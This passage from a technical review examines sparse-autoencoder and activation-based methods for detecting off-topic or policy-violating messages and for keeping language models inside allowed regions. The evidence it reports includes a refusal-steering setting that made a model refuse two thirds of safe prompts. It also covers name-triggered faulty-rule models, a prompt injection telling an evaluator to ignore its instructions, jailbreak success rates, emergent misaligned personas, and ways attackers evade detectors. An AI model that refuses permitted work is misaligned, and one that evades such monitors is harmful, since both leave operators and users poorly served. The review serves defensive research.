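The cluster distance does badly on plain activations but works well on SAE latents. A Mahalanobis distance that accounts for correlations between entries, or a mixture of Gaussians, does almost as well without any dictionary. The best choice also varied by model. The SAE's advantage is that a detector can use few latents. On Gemma 4 26B, the frequency method used only 25, few enough for a person to read all their labels. It was also weaker on that model, with an AUROC of 0.856, and caught only 26% of the unsafe examples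 at a 5% false alarm rate.

Results for image classifiers are also mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares an image's latents at several layers with the average for its predicted class. On one classifier, this method's average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar subjects was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best rival. On another, it was 0.896, compared with 0.893. On the first classifier, much of the gain came from images such as handwritten digits and textures, and the method roughly tied with the best rival on the two hardest test sets.

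### Models with a hidden faulty rule

It is harder to detect that a model has started answering differently when theaspect of the questions hasn't changed. Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied this using "quirky" models, which answer correctly or follow a faulty rule of thumb depending on the name in the prompt. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on simple questions about topics such as arithmetic, cities and science, with "Alice" and 15 similar names for correct answers and "Bob" and 15 others for faulty ones.

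The detectors learned only from trusted examples, which were easy questions with four of the Alice names. The test used hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. A good detector therefore had to flag the faulty rule without having seen it, and ignore the new names and the greater difficulty.

For Llama, Johnston and colleagues applied their two latent scores, the count of unseen latents and the distance that treats latents as uncorrelated, to a dictionary trained on the original model. The plain activations got a full Mahalanobis distance and a *local outlier factor*, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Grouping the results in the paper's appendix by task gives these AUROCs:

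| Tasks for Llama 3.1 8B | Mahalanobis, activations | Outlier factor, activations | Unseen latents | Distance, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Three tasks where Llama had not learned the faulty rule | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| All ten | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.737 | 0.729 |

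Every detector was nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on everything else, so the overall averages don't reflect performance on any task. The averages also include three tasks with nothing to detect. Without those three, all four detectors average between 0.84 and 0.86.

The population task was also flawed. With the Alice names, the correct answer was always "true" in the easy questions and never in the hard ones, so even normal test examples looked different from the trusted ones. The sentiment task is the clearer failure, because Llama had learned the faulty rule there and none of the four scores could detect it.

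Results also depended on the model. On the population task, the outlier factor scored 0.99 with Mistral but 0.58 with Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between the results of the unseen-latent count and the Mahalanobis distance, and suggests that detectors based on activations make the same distinctions. Because the results cluster near 1 and near 0.5, a high correlation is almost unavoidable, and it doesn't show that the two methods flag the same examples. The table does support the narrower conclusion that the SAE didn't succeed on any task where plain activations had failed.

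A change of subject should usually be easier to detect than a change of rule, because the text itself is different. The experiment is still a reason for caution about using latents to check how an assistant answers as well as what it is answering.

### Unfamiliar text that is not off-topic

*At the Edge of Understanding* shows how strongly a detector can react to novelty that has nothing to do with the subject. Its "energy score" combines reconstruction error with the activity of rare latents:

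```
F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)
```

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the training text, and p_i is the share of training examples on which latent i fires. A latent that fires on one example in ten contributes 2.2 times its value, and a latent that fires on one in a thousand contributes 6.9 times.

The main experiment used a small model trained only on simple stories without typing errors. These were the average scores:

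| Text | Energy score |
|---|---|
| Simple stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Simple stories with a typo in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Typos raised the score more than a switch to poetry did, so an airline that used such a score might be more likely to reject a baggage question with typos than a poem without them. This model is an extreme case because it processes text one character at a time and its training data contained no typos. But the score also rose in Llama 3.1 8B, from 771.8 to 858.9, when 80% of the words contained a typo.

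Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from their safe sample. The frequency method's AUROC for unsafe content fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, which means that safe text, including the added kinds, tended to score higher than unsafe text. A domain gate should flag unfamiliar subjects, so high scores for the added text would not always be errors there. But an operator can't tell from the score alone whether a message is off-topic, harmful or merely phrased in a new way.

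The clusters help to separate unsafe examples from harmless new ones. On every model, two to nine clusters held half of the unsafe examples, one to three held half of the harmless new examples, and no cluster was in both groups. Chen and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores separately for each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the harmless new ones. This raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on all six models.

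A one percent sample can still require many labels. A single cluster for Llama 3 8B contained 60,372 unsafe examples, so the sample for that model included more than 600. The correction requires outside examples, and not having to collect them was the main attraction of the approach. The correction also works without an SAE, since the Gaussian mixture on plain activations reached between 0.90 and 0.985 with the same labels.

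## Can a policy be expressed as a region?

A policy can be expressed as a region only in part. Once a model has read a set of rules, its activations differ enough between compliant and violating conversations for a region to separate many of them. But the best-documented method does not use a sparse autoencoder dictionary, and it works well only with separate regions for different kinds of rule. It is also unclear how much such regions track the rules themselves rather than the topics and tone that usually accompany a violation.

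### Distance from compliant conversations

Rachmil and colleagues use the activation x at the last token of a conversation. From a sample of compliant conversations they compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The matrix's eigenvectors u₁, u₂, ... are directions at right angles along which the sample is uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λ_i is the variance along u_i. Whitening expresses the distance from the mean along each direction in standard deviations, and the score combines the first k of them:

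```
y_i  = u_i·(x − μ) / √λ_i
s(x) = √(y₁² + y₂² + ... + y_k²)
```

With every direction included, s(x) is the full Mahalanobis distance. Rachmil and colleagues keep only the 15 directions with the largest variance.

The method has to discard most directions because its samples are small. GPT-4o wrote 100 examples for each category of rule, and 100 points can vary in at most 99 directions. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 entries, so the estimated variance is zero in nearly all directions, and the formula would divide by zero. Directions with a tiny estimated variance also cause trouble, because dividing by an underestimate magnifies noise. The exact number of directions kept, k, matters little. On Llama, values of k from 10 to 50 gave F1 scores between 72.4% and 76.7%.

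Discarding directions can hide a violation completely. Suppose that an airline's compliant conversations differ a lot in length, somewhat in formality, and hardly at all in whether the assistant grants a forbidden refund:

| Direction | Variance in the compliant sample | Shift caused by a violation | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Formality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
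| Forbidden refund | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

The violation scores 10 if all three directions count and 0 if only the first two do. Compliant conversations differ most from one another along the directions with the largest variance, but a rule they all obey may show up as a direction with almost no variance. The method can therefore detect a violation only if the violation also shifts the activation along directions in which compliant conversations vary.

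Rachmil and colleagues' method needs a few labelled violations, although they call it training-free. They use these to choose the layer with the highest AUROC, and then the threshold that maximises the share of violations caught minus the share of compliant conversations flagged.

### Results on DynaBench and on real agents

The main test is DynaBench, a benchmark of policies and labelled conversations that Hoover and colleagues released in 2025. Its human-written test set covers 12 categories of rules, such as transactions and information leakage.

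Whitening reached an F1 of 86.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and 75.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes scored only 44.7% and 63.8%, but F1 depends on the threshold, so a probe that ranks conversations well can still score badly. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the conversations as text, scored 70.1%, and DynaGuard-8B, which was fine-tuned on DynaBench's training set, scored 73.1%.

GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by current standards. Rachmil and colleagues checked their synthetic examples with GPT-5.1, whose labels matched 96% of DynaBench's own. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a strong judge would be much more reliable than whitening. Whitening is faster, adding 0.03 to 0.05 seconds when the model's activations are already available, while GPT-4o-mini took about 1.5 seconds per conversation.

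Whitening also withstood a prompt injection that told the evaluator to ignore its instructions and answer a different question. Its F1 with Llama fell from 75.6% to 72.4%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell to 53.9% and DynaGuard's to 57.7%. But this attack targets systems that write out a verdict, and whitening does not. An attack designed to move the activation towards μ would be a fairer test.

Other ways of scoring activations also did fairly well:

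| Method | F1, Qwen2.5-7B | F1, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 78.5% | 66.2% |
| Energy score (not the formula in *At the Edge of Understanding*) | 66.4% | 72.1% |
| Whitening | 82.2% | 74.3% |

Whitening scores 82.2% on Qwen2.5-7B in this comparison but 86.0% in the main results. The lower number probably comes from the first version of the paper, from December 2025, which reported a lead of up to 9% over the other detectors; 82.2 is 9.1 points above DynaGuard's 73.1. The revision seems to have updated the main results but not this comparison. If so, whitening leads nearest neighbours by 3.7 points (82.2 − 78.5), since subtracting 78.5 from 86.0 would mix two versions of the experiment.

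Rachmil and colleagues put false positives at 83% for transactions but 41% for rules based on HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. Yet the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B for transactions had an AUROC of 0.98 on the test set. The score evidently ranks these conversations well, so the many false positives suggest that the threshold was too low.

The same problem appeared with real agents. Rachmil and colleagues searched past runs from Yao and colleagues' τ-bench, the customer-service test whose airline policy applied to the refund cases above. They found only 25 runs that broke a policy and paired them with 25 that complied. The AUROC was 0.87, though with so few runs the true value could be from about 0.77 to 0.97. With the threshold from the synthetic examples, F1 was 0.67. Flagging all 50 runs would give the same F1, since half the flags would be right and no violation would be missed.

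Resetting the threshold with 14 labelled runs raised F1 to 0.86. Using 50 runs gave 0.87, but the whole test contains only 50 runs, so that threshold may have been chosen on the test runs themselves. An operator would need real violations to reset the threshold this way, and these were rare in τ-bench, where the researchers found only 25.

### A polytope learned from labels

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn the boundary itself from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Their Safety Polytope is an intersection of half-spaces, like the allowed-set region, but training sets the position of each flat boundary, or *facet*:

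```
f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)                          concept encoder, 16,384 entries
x is safe if φ_k·f(x) ≤ ξ_k for every facet k
```

The concept encoder has the same form as an SAE's encoder and a similar sparsity penalty, but it has no decoder and is not trained to reconstruct its input. Instead, training pushes safe examples inside every facet by some margin and each unsafe example outside the facet assigned to it. If refunds and baggage are both safe, the encoder can represent them identically without increasing the loss. Its features therefore separate the labels but are not a dictionary of what the model represents.

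The safe region is convex in the features f but not necessarily in the activations x. For a one-dimensional activation x with features f₁ = ReLU(x) and f₂ = ReLU(−x), the facet −f₁ − f₂ ≤ −1 accepts activations that are at most −1 or at least 1 and rejects those in between. A learned polytope can therefore include two separate groups of compliant activations while excluding the points between them, which an allowed set for a ReLU dictionary cannot do.

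An ordinary neural network with the same number of parameters classified examples more accurately on all three models:

| Model | Safety Polytope | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% |

On Llama2-7B the polytope made about three times as many errors. What an operator gets in return is a set of facets to inspect.

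Chen and colleagues inspected the facets with BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled with 14 categories of harm, which they did not use in training. Without the concept encoder, one facet was strongly associated with eight categories. The associations were more concentrated when the encoder was included. In examples about child abuse, masking words showed that one facet responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. Chen and colleagues rescaled the associations so that the strongest in each category equals 1. This weakens the comparison across categories, because a facet can appear specific to a category even if it is only weakly related to it.

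These facets respond to harmful subjects. The labels don't cover an operator's rules, and a company that changed its refund policy would have to relabel its examples and train a new polytope.

### Moving an activation back inside

The polytope can also be used to correct the model. At each token, Chen and colleagues look for the nearest activation that satisfies every facet:

```
minimise ‖x' − x‖₁   subject to   φ_k·f(x') ≤ ξ_k for every k
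```

The method approximates the answer with 100 small optimisation steps, and the model then continues from the adjusted activation x'. For a single flat facet, such as 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ ≤ 1, the solution is easy to find. The activation (1, 2) gives 2.2, which is 1.2 above the limit. The smallest change, measured by the sum of absolute differences, lowers only the second entry, because its coefficient is larger (0.8 rather than 0.6). Lowering that entry by 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 gives (1, 0.5), which lies on the boundary.

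Chen and colleagues trained the polytope on successful and failed attempts to make each model produce harmful text, using its three most effective kinds of attack. They then tested it on nine kinds:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

Nearly all the remaining successful attacks on Qwen2-1.5B come from one adaptive attack, which still succeeded every time. None of the other eight succeeded more than 1.5% of the time. The ordinary network was a better classifier but a much worse guide for steering, and attacks on Ministral-8B still succeeded about 41% of the time on average. Good detection evidently does not guarantee that moving an activation across the boundary will change the model's behaviour in the right way.

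Steering lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by at most 0.1 points, but this doesn't show that the region contains ordinary exam questions. When Chen and colleagues used the same polytope to replace any flagged token with "Sorry", Ministral-8B's accuracy dropped from 63.4% to 28.5%. If the flagged questions were as hard as the rest, the polytope flagged more than half of all the questions. Steering presumably preserved the scores because its corrections were too small to change which answer the model chose.

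Blocking an attack doesn't guarantee a good reply. Chen and colleagues observed that models, particularly Ministral-8B, produced incoherent text under many attacks. An airline wants its assistant to refuse a forbidden refund politely and explain the rule, but an activation can be on the right side of every facet without producing such a reply.

### Two planes and a cone

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept encoder with an SAE. They first trained the SAE to reconstruct activations from BeaverTails text, then trained it jointly with the facets, keeping the reconstruction term in the loss. Each category of harm had its own polytope.

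On Qwen3.5-9B, two facets worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, and accuracy for each category was roughly 95% to 99%. In earlier tests on Qwen2-1.5B with random starting directions, the best number of facets ranged from 5 to 25. Uehara and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that a few linear directions can describe the boundary of each category in a sparse feature space.

The agreement on two may come partly from how they chose the number. They grouped the unsafe examples and chose the number of groups with the best *silhouette score*, which measures how well separated the groups are. The score is undefined for a single group, so two was the lowest possible choice. Starting the facets from ordinary clusters of activations worked about as well, and the SAE did not significantly improve the polytope's accuracy (p = 0.11).

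Uehara and colleagues also tried replacing each half-space with a cone:

```
x is unsafe if the angle between z(x) − a_k and φ_k is less than α_k, for any k
```

Here z(x) is the vector of latents, a_k is the tip of the cone and φ_k is its axis. At α_k = 90° the cone is a half-space, and at smaller angles it removes a narrower part of the space. A single model with 36 constraints for all the categories reached 95.6% with cones and 94.0% with flat facets. But the cone formula rescales each φ_k to length 1, and Uehara and colleagues attribute the polytope's lower score to its uneven φ_k lengths, so the cone shape may have contributed little to the improvement.

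All these accuracies were measured on BeaverTails text. On a separate set of 482 prompts, Qwen2-1.5B with no added defence blocked 82.4% of harmful requests and allowed 96.5% of helpful ones. Adding the polytope changed these figures to 84.1% and 89.3%, so the model blocked slightly more harmful requests but about three times as many helpful ones. A region that closely fits one labelled dataset may not transfer to messages from other sources.

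### Latents for harmful subjects and personas

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Qwen2.5-3B using text about pornography, politics, violence and terror. They published labels for 1,758 latents related to those subjects.

They found the latents with pairs of queries. A language model rewrote each query to remove one concept while keeping everything else as similar as possible. For each latent they then computed

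```
freq = share of pairs in which it fires on the original but not on the rewrite
```

A latent that fires on 40 of 100 originals, but not on the rewrites of 30 of those, has a frequency of 0.30. The measure doesn't count changes in the other direction, where a latent fires only on the rewrite. A latent that fired at random on half of all queries would score about 0.25, the cut-off that Weng and colleagues used to compare dictionaries. Random changes of this size are unlikely between two nearly identical queries. When selecting latents to label, Weng and colleagues also required that each latent fire mostly on the originals.

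The number of latents found depended heavily on sparsity. At layer 17, a dictionary with 20 active latents yielded 366 related to the four subjects, one with 200 yielded 1,160, and one with 2,000 yielded none. The labels were also rough, with an average correlation of 0.33 between predicted and actual activations for the best of three labelling models. An operator could use these latents to find passages about violence, but would need to check the passages before relying on a particular label.

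Latents that track topics are better suited to identifying domains than policies. Suppose an airline lets its assistant say whether an election will disrupt flights but not recommend a candidate. A latent for elections could activate on both replies, so blocking every reply that activates it would also block permitted answers.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how a model answers rather than the topic of its answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared SAE latents before and after fine-tuning and found several that correspond to misaligned personas. A latent for a toxic persona controlled the behaviour most strongly and helped predict which models would show it.

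An airline could use a persona latent to detect that its assistant has become hostile or deceptive in general. The latent would be much less useful for detecting an improper refund, since a friendly assistant that misreads the fare rules has the same persona as one that reads them correctly.

### Does compliance form one region?

Rachmil and colleagues print a DynaBench conversation in which a landscaping company's policy requires its agent to grant discounts of up to 15% on request and refuse larger ones. The agent quotes $10,005, the customer offers $8,504, and the agent replies that the price is final. The benchmark labels this reply a violation, but it would comply with a policy that forbids all discounts.

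As with the airline's refunds, no fixed region can work, so the model has to read the policy first. A single boundary could then work for every policy, but only if the model computed whether the reply broke the policy and represented the result in much the same way each time.

Rachmil and colleagues' results offer little support for a single boundary. With one whitening transformation for all 12 categories, the AUROC on DynaBench was 0.67. Separate transformations raised it to 0.84. They also merged related categories into larger groups:

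| Number of groups | F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.75 |

This method could still miss a feature that violations in all 12 categories share. Pooling the categories adds the differences between them to the sample's variance, so the 15 directions that whitening keeps may mostly describe subject matter. Whitening would discard a shared violation feature that had less variance than those directions.

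Rachmil and colleagues attribute the weak Mahalanobis scores to the use of every direction and to the lack of separate statistics for each category. In the same results, whitening with a single group also scored 0.67, so the missing categories may account for most of the difference, rather than the use of every direction.

In practice, a policy needs several regions and a way to choose among them. The first version of the method chose the category whose mean activation was closest in direction to the current activation. If it chose the wrong category, it would compare a refund with, for example, the privacy standards, and could miss a violation that looks normal by those standards.

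### Telling compliance from tone

Any difference between compliant and violating examples can produce a high benchmark score. In one pair that Rachmil and colleagues print, the rule forbids revealing the maximum discount. The compliant reply has three sentences and ends with an offer of further help, while the violating reply is a single blunt sentence stating a maximum of 20%. A classifier could tell these two apart by length or warmth alone.

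Some of the wider results are also consistent with a score that responds to general impropriety. Separation was better in models that resist harmful requests well than in Mistral-7B, which resists them less. Rachmil and colleagues conclude that better-aligned models represent policy violations more distinctly, but this may be true of anything improper. The score for information leakage worked best in an early layer, where a model is less likely to have compared a reply with a rule.

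Other results are harder to explain by tone alone. F1 was 0.88 for rules that depend on several turns of a conversation and 0.85 for the rest, although F1 also rises with the share of violations in a group. In one τ-bench run, the agent called a tool that did not exist but broke none of the airline's rules. The method correctly counted the run as compliant, so at least in that case it distinguished faulty behaviour from a rule violation.

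A better control would keep the conversation fixed and change the policy. Take two replies to a request for a 10% discount and two policies, one that requires the agent to grant it and one that forbids all discounts. Suppose that a score depends only on tone, and refusals sound less friendly:

| Policy | Reply | Verdict | Score that follows tone | Score that follows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
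| Discount required | Grants it | Compliant | 3 | 3 |
| Discount required | Refuses it | Violation | 5 | 5 |
| Discounts forbidden | Grants it | Violation | 3 | 5 |
| Discounts forbidden | Refuses it | Compliant | 5 | 3 |

The tone and compliance scores are identical on the first two rows, so a benchmark with only that policy could not distinguish them. On all four rows, the AUROC is 0.5 for tone and 1 for compliance. Each reply appears once as a violation and once as compliant, so no property of the reply alone can predict the verdict. No property of the policy alone can predict it either, since each policy has one verdict of each kind.

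The same design works for facts. Weng and colleagues' pairs change the subject of a query and keep the rest. A pair that tests a policy should instead keep the subject, wording and reply the same and change a detail the rule depends on. In the landscaping conversation, a one-dollar change in the customer's offer would be enough. Fifteen percent of $10,005 is $1,500.75, so an offer of $8,504 requires a slightly larger discount than the agent may give, and by the letter of the policy the agent was right to refuse. The benchmark's label does not account for this. Had the customer offered $8,505, the refusal would have been a violation. A score that tracks the policy should put the two refusals on opposite sides of its threshold, which is possible only if the model has done the arithmetic.

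## What happens when a model is held inside a region?

Holding a model inside a region usually makes it somewhat worse at the task the operator wants it to keep doing. The loss is small when the operator limits a single direction, or changes latents only after a detector has flagged the message, but can be severe when the operator intervenes strongly on every message. There is little evidence so far on using an SAE to confine a model to a whole domain.

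### What each method overwrites

Write A for the allowed set, F for the latents an operator wants to change, c for the value to give them, and v for a direction of length 1. The main methods replace the activation x with one of these:

```
filter    x' = b_dec + Σ_{i in A} z_i u_i         drops the reconstruction error
zero      x' = x − Σ_{j in F} z_j u_j             keeps the error
clamp     x' = x + Σ_{j in F} (c − z_j) u_j       keeps the error
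cap       x' = x − v · min(v·x − τ, 0)            uses no dictionary
```

Clamping a refusal latent to a large positive c amplifies it, and clamping a subject's latents to a c at or below zero suppresses that subject. The filter is equivalent to zeroing every latent outside the allowed set and discarding the reconstruction error.

A filter can discard the dictionary's reconstruction error or keep it, and neither option is satisfactory. The 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B that Engels and colleagues tested left about 31% of the variance unexplained, so a filter that discarded the error would lose that variance even if the operator allowed every latent. If the filter keeps the error, any forbidden content that the dictionary failed to capture passes through unchanged.

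In the planar example, with A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), suppose the operator allows A and forbids B and C. The activation (−1, 0) fires B and C at 0.5 each. The SAE rebuilds the activation as (−0.5, 0), which leaves an error of (−0.5, 0).

| Method | New activation | Latents that fire if the SAE encodes it again |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | B and C at 0.5 |
| Filter | (0, 0) | None |
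| Zero B and C | (−0.5, 0) | B and C at 0.25 |
| Clamp B and C at −1 | (0.5, 0) | A at 0.5 |

Zeroing leaves half of the forbidden content in place, because that half was in the reconstruction error. Clamping at −1 moves the activation into the region but also activates latent A, which is unrelated to the message. The filter leaves nothing for the next layer to use. In a larger dictionary, even a filtered activation can activate a forbidden latent if the allowed directions overlap with that latent's encoder weights.

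### Removing everything the operator did not ask for

Hernandez (2025), in the MIT master's thesis *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, argues that developers should specify the knowledge and abilities a language model keeps and restrict everything else by default. Most safeguards instead list things to block. Hernandez calls this approach *passive scoping*. It applies the information security principle of *least privilege*, under which each user or program gets only the access its job requires.

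Developers can't foresee every attack that someone will try or every unwanted ability that a model will pick up in training, and a blocklist covers only the ones they have thought of. Hernandez therefore argues that passive scoping would ease concerns about both attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Hernandez also argues in the thesis that researchers have neglected one way of doing it, which is to edit a model's weights or activations after training.

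The analogy with file permissions is weaker for latents than for abilities. Denying access to one file doesn't affect the others, but a model may use the same latent for percentages in both tax advice and refund calculations. Removing that latent to block tax advice would also make the refund calculations worse, while keeping it would leave the model with part of its ability to give tax advice.

Hernandez implements the idea with an SAE filter, and concludes in the thesis that such filters leave room for improvement but make models safer than prompting or LoRA fine-tuning does. LoRA trains small additional matrices while leaving the original weights fixed.

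Beating prompting and fine-tuning may not be difficult. In a LessWrong post, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, a group that includes Hernandez, tried to restrict Llama 3.2 3B to science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They used the exam questions in MMLU and counted a rejected question as a wrong answer:

| Method | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
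| None | 50.7% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.3% | 65.8% | 57.3% | 65.0% |
| Prompt telling the model to reject other subjects | 47.6% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Linear probe that rejects other subjects | 43.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.3% |

Fine-tuning hardly confined the model. The probe blocked nearly everything outside STEM and lowered STEM accuracy by seven points. With the 1B model, STEM accuracy fell much further, from 38% to 20%. Delcourt and colleagues did not test an SAE and suspected that training one would be too expensive for this purpose.

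The probe detects an out-of-domain question and blocks it without changing the model's internal computation. If Hernandez's baselines were as weak as these, a filter could easily outperform both and still do worse than a simple detector that blocks such questions. An operator choosing between the filter and the detector would want to see them compared directly.

### Turning up a refusal latent

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a latent that makes the model refuse, rather than intervening on the unwanted subjects themselves. They trained a TopK dictionary with 24,576 latents on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small model that already had extensive safety training.

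Finding the latent took a single prompt, a request for a manual on making Molotov cocktails. Fewer than 100 latents fired on two or more tokens of the model's refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested candidates from this group on 250 questions and picked latent 22373, which raised refusals most consistently. They then held it at 10 or 12:

| Measure | No change | Safety prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
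|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58% | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6% | 18% | 41% | 68% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 56% | 29% | 43% | 33% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69% | 68% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83% | 84% | 70% | 36% |

At a setting of 12, the model refused nearly every unsafe prompt but also two thirds of the safe ones. Reminding the model in the prompt to consider safety worked slightly better against multi-turn attacks and barely lowered exam scores.

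The benchmark losses are harder to explain than the extra refusals, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the model refused a benchmark question. It gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than the others. Reconstruction error can't explain this, since they added the error back before the next layer. When they amplified a latent for Western philosophy instead, the model's output included the claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Accuracy also fell by as much or more, so it is unclear whether refusal itself caused the losses.

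The most likely cause is therefore the large, constant push along one direction. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly. Holding a refusal latent at 2.5 raised its refusal rate on unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered its MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

How much usefulness a model loses probably depends on which latents one changes and how. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* selects latents by comparing the same harmful request with and without the text meant to get it past the model's safeguards, then shifts those latents. On four models and 13 kinds of attack, the method balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as defences that work on plain activations. These results make SAE steering look more practical than the Phi-3 experiment does, though the model may still lose some usefulness.

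### Suppressing one subject

*Unlearning* means making a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to do this with SAE latents in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

One latent in the small model Gemma 2B fired on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues changed its value while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the latent to zero, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. It switched to a wrong answer, with equal confidence, only when they pushed the latent to between −18 and −20. Performance on unrelated exam questions didn't suffer.

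Setting a latent to zero may fail because other latents, the reconstruction error and later layers still carry the knowledge. A negative clamp works by adding a large negative multiple of the latent's direction. For an airline, the result in the bat example would be worse than a refusal, because a customer who asked about tax would get a confident wrong answer.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction matters. They used the chosen latents to determine when to intervene, but injected the directions of random latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the random directions removed much less of the target knowledge than the correct ones. On the original Gemma 2B they worked equally well, which suggests that the encoder served as a detector and the injected vector merely disrupted the model. Intervening on ten or more latents had similar or larger side effects than RMU, an established technique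 that fine-tunes the weights.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, made the detector explicit. Their *dynamic guardrail* works in four steps:

1. Compare each latent's average squared activation on text to forget and text to keep. Of the latents with the highest ratios, select those most active on the text to forget, typically 10 to 20.
2. For a new input, compute the share of tokens on which at least one selected latent fires.
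3. Compare this share with a threshold, usually the 95th percentile for the text to keep.
4. If the share is higher, set all the selected latents to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

They tested it on Gemma 2 2B with a 16,000-latent dictionary at layer 3. The test used only questions that the original model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, so it starts at 100%, and guessing would give 25%:

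| Method | WMDP-Bio (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic guardrail | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Each row shows the method's best setting among those that kept at least 99% of MMLU accuracy, so all the results are somewhat optimistic. With the guardrail, the model answers two fewer of 305 MMLU questions correctly.

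The guardrail also worked on two very similar sets of text. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the Harry Potter books, then tried to make it forget the books while keeping what it knew from a fan encyclopaedia about them. Its score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the encyclopaedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. The model's ability to recite the books fell by only 45%, so the guardrail was much better at suppressing answers about the books than at suppressing recitation.

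The detector provides most of the protection for the model's knowledge of other subjects. When Muhamed and colleagues clamped their selected latents without first using the detector to check the whole input, strong clamps removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, similarly argues that later methods combining suppression, refusal and a gate can outperform constant steering even if the latents are no more meaningful.

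A gate on the whole input, like a tolerance for stray latents, can miss a short tax question in a long complaint about baggage. If the tax question is long enough to trigger the gate, the guardrail clamps the tax latents throughout the message, including the baggage complaint. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the clamp is also triggered by about 5% of text like the sample it is meant to leave unchanged.

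The knowledge also stays in the weights. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) gives this as one reason to use the SAE to guide a change to the weights instead. This removes the need for a run-time gate, but the operator must then make sure the altered weights preserve everything else. Attackers can weaken defences of this kind by retraining the model or by searching for inputs that hide forbidden content from a detector.

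### Capping one direction

A model can be held inside a region without using a dictionary. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere (2026) kept a model's activations on one side of a single boundary. They had models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and averaged the activations for each. They then subtracted the average over these characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour. This gives a direction, the *assistant axis*, and the model's position along it measures how much it resembles its usual self.

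*Activation capping* sets a minimum τ for the projection onto this axis. If τ is 5 and an activation's projection is 2, the method adds 3 units along the axis. It leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. The method doesn't alter anything at right angles to the axis, so there is no reconstruction error to keep or discard. The space of characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chats, and Lu and colleagues think much of the rest concerns the content and syntax of the reply.

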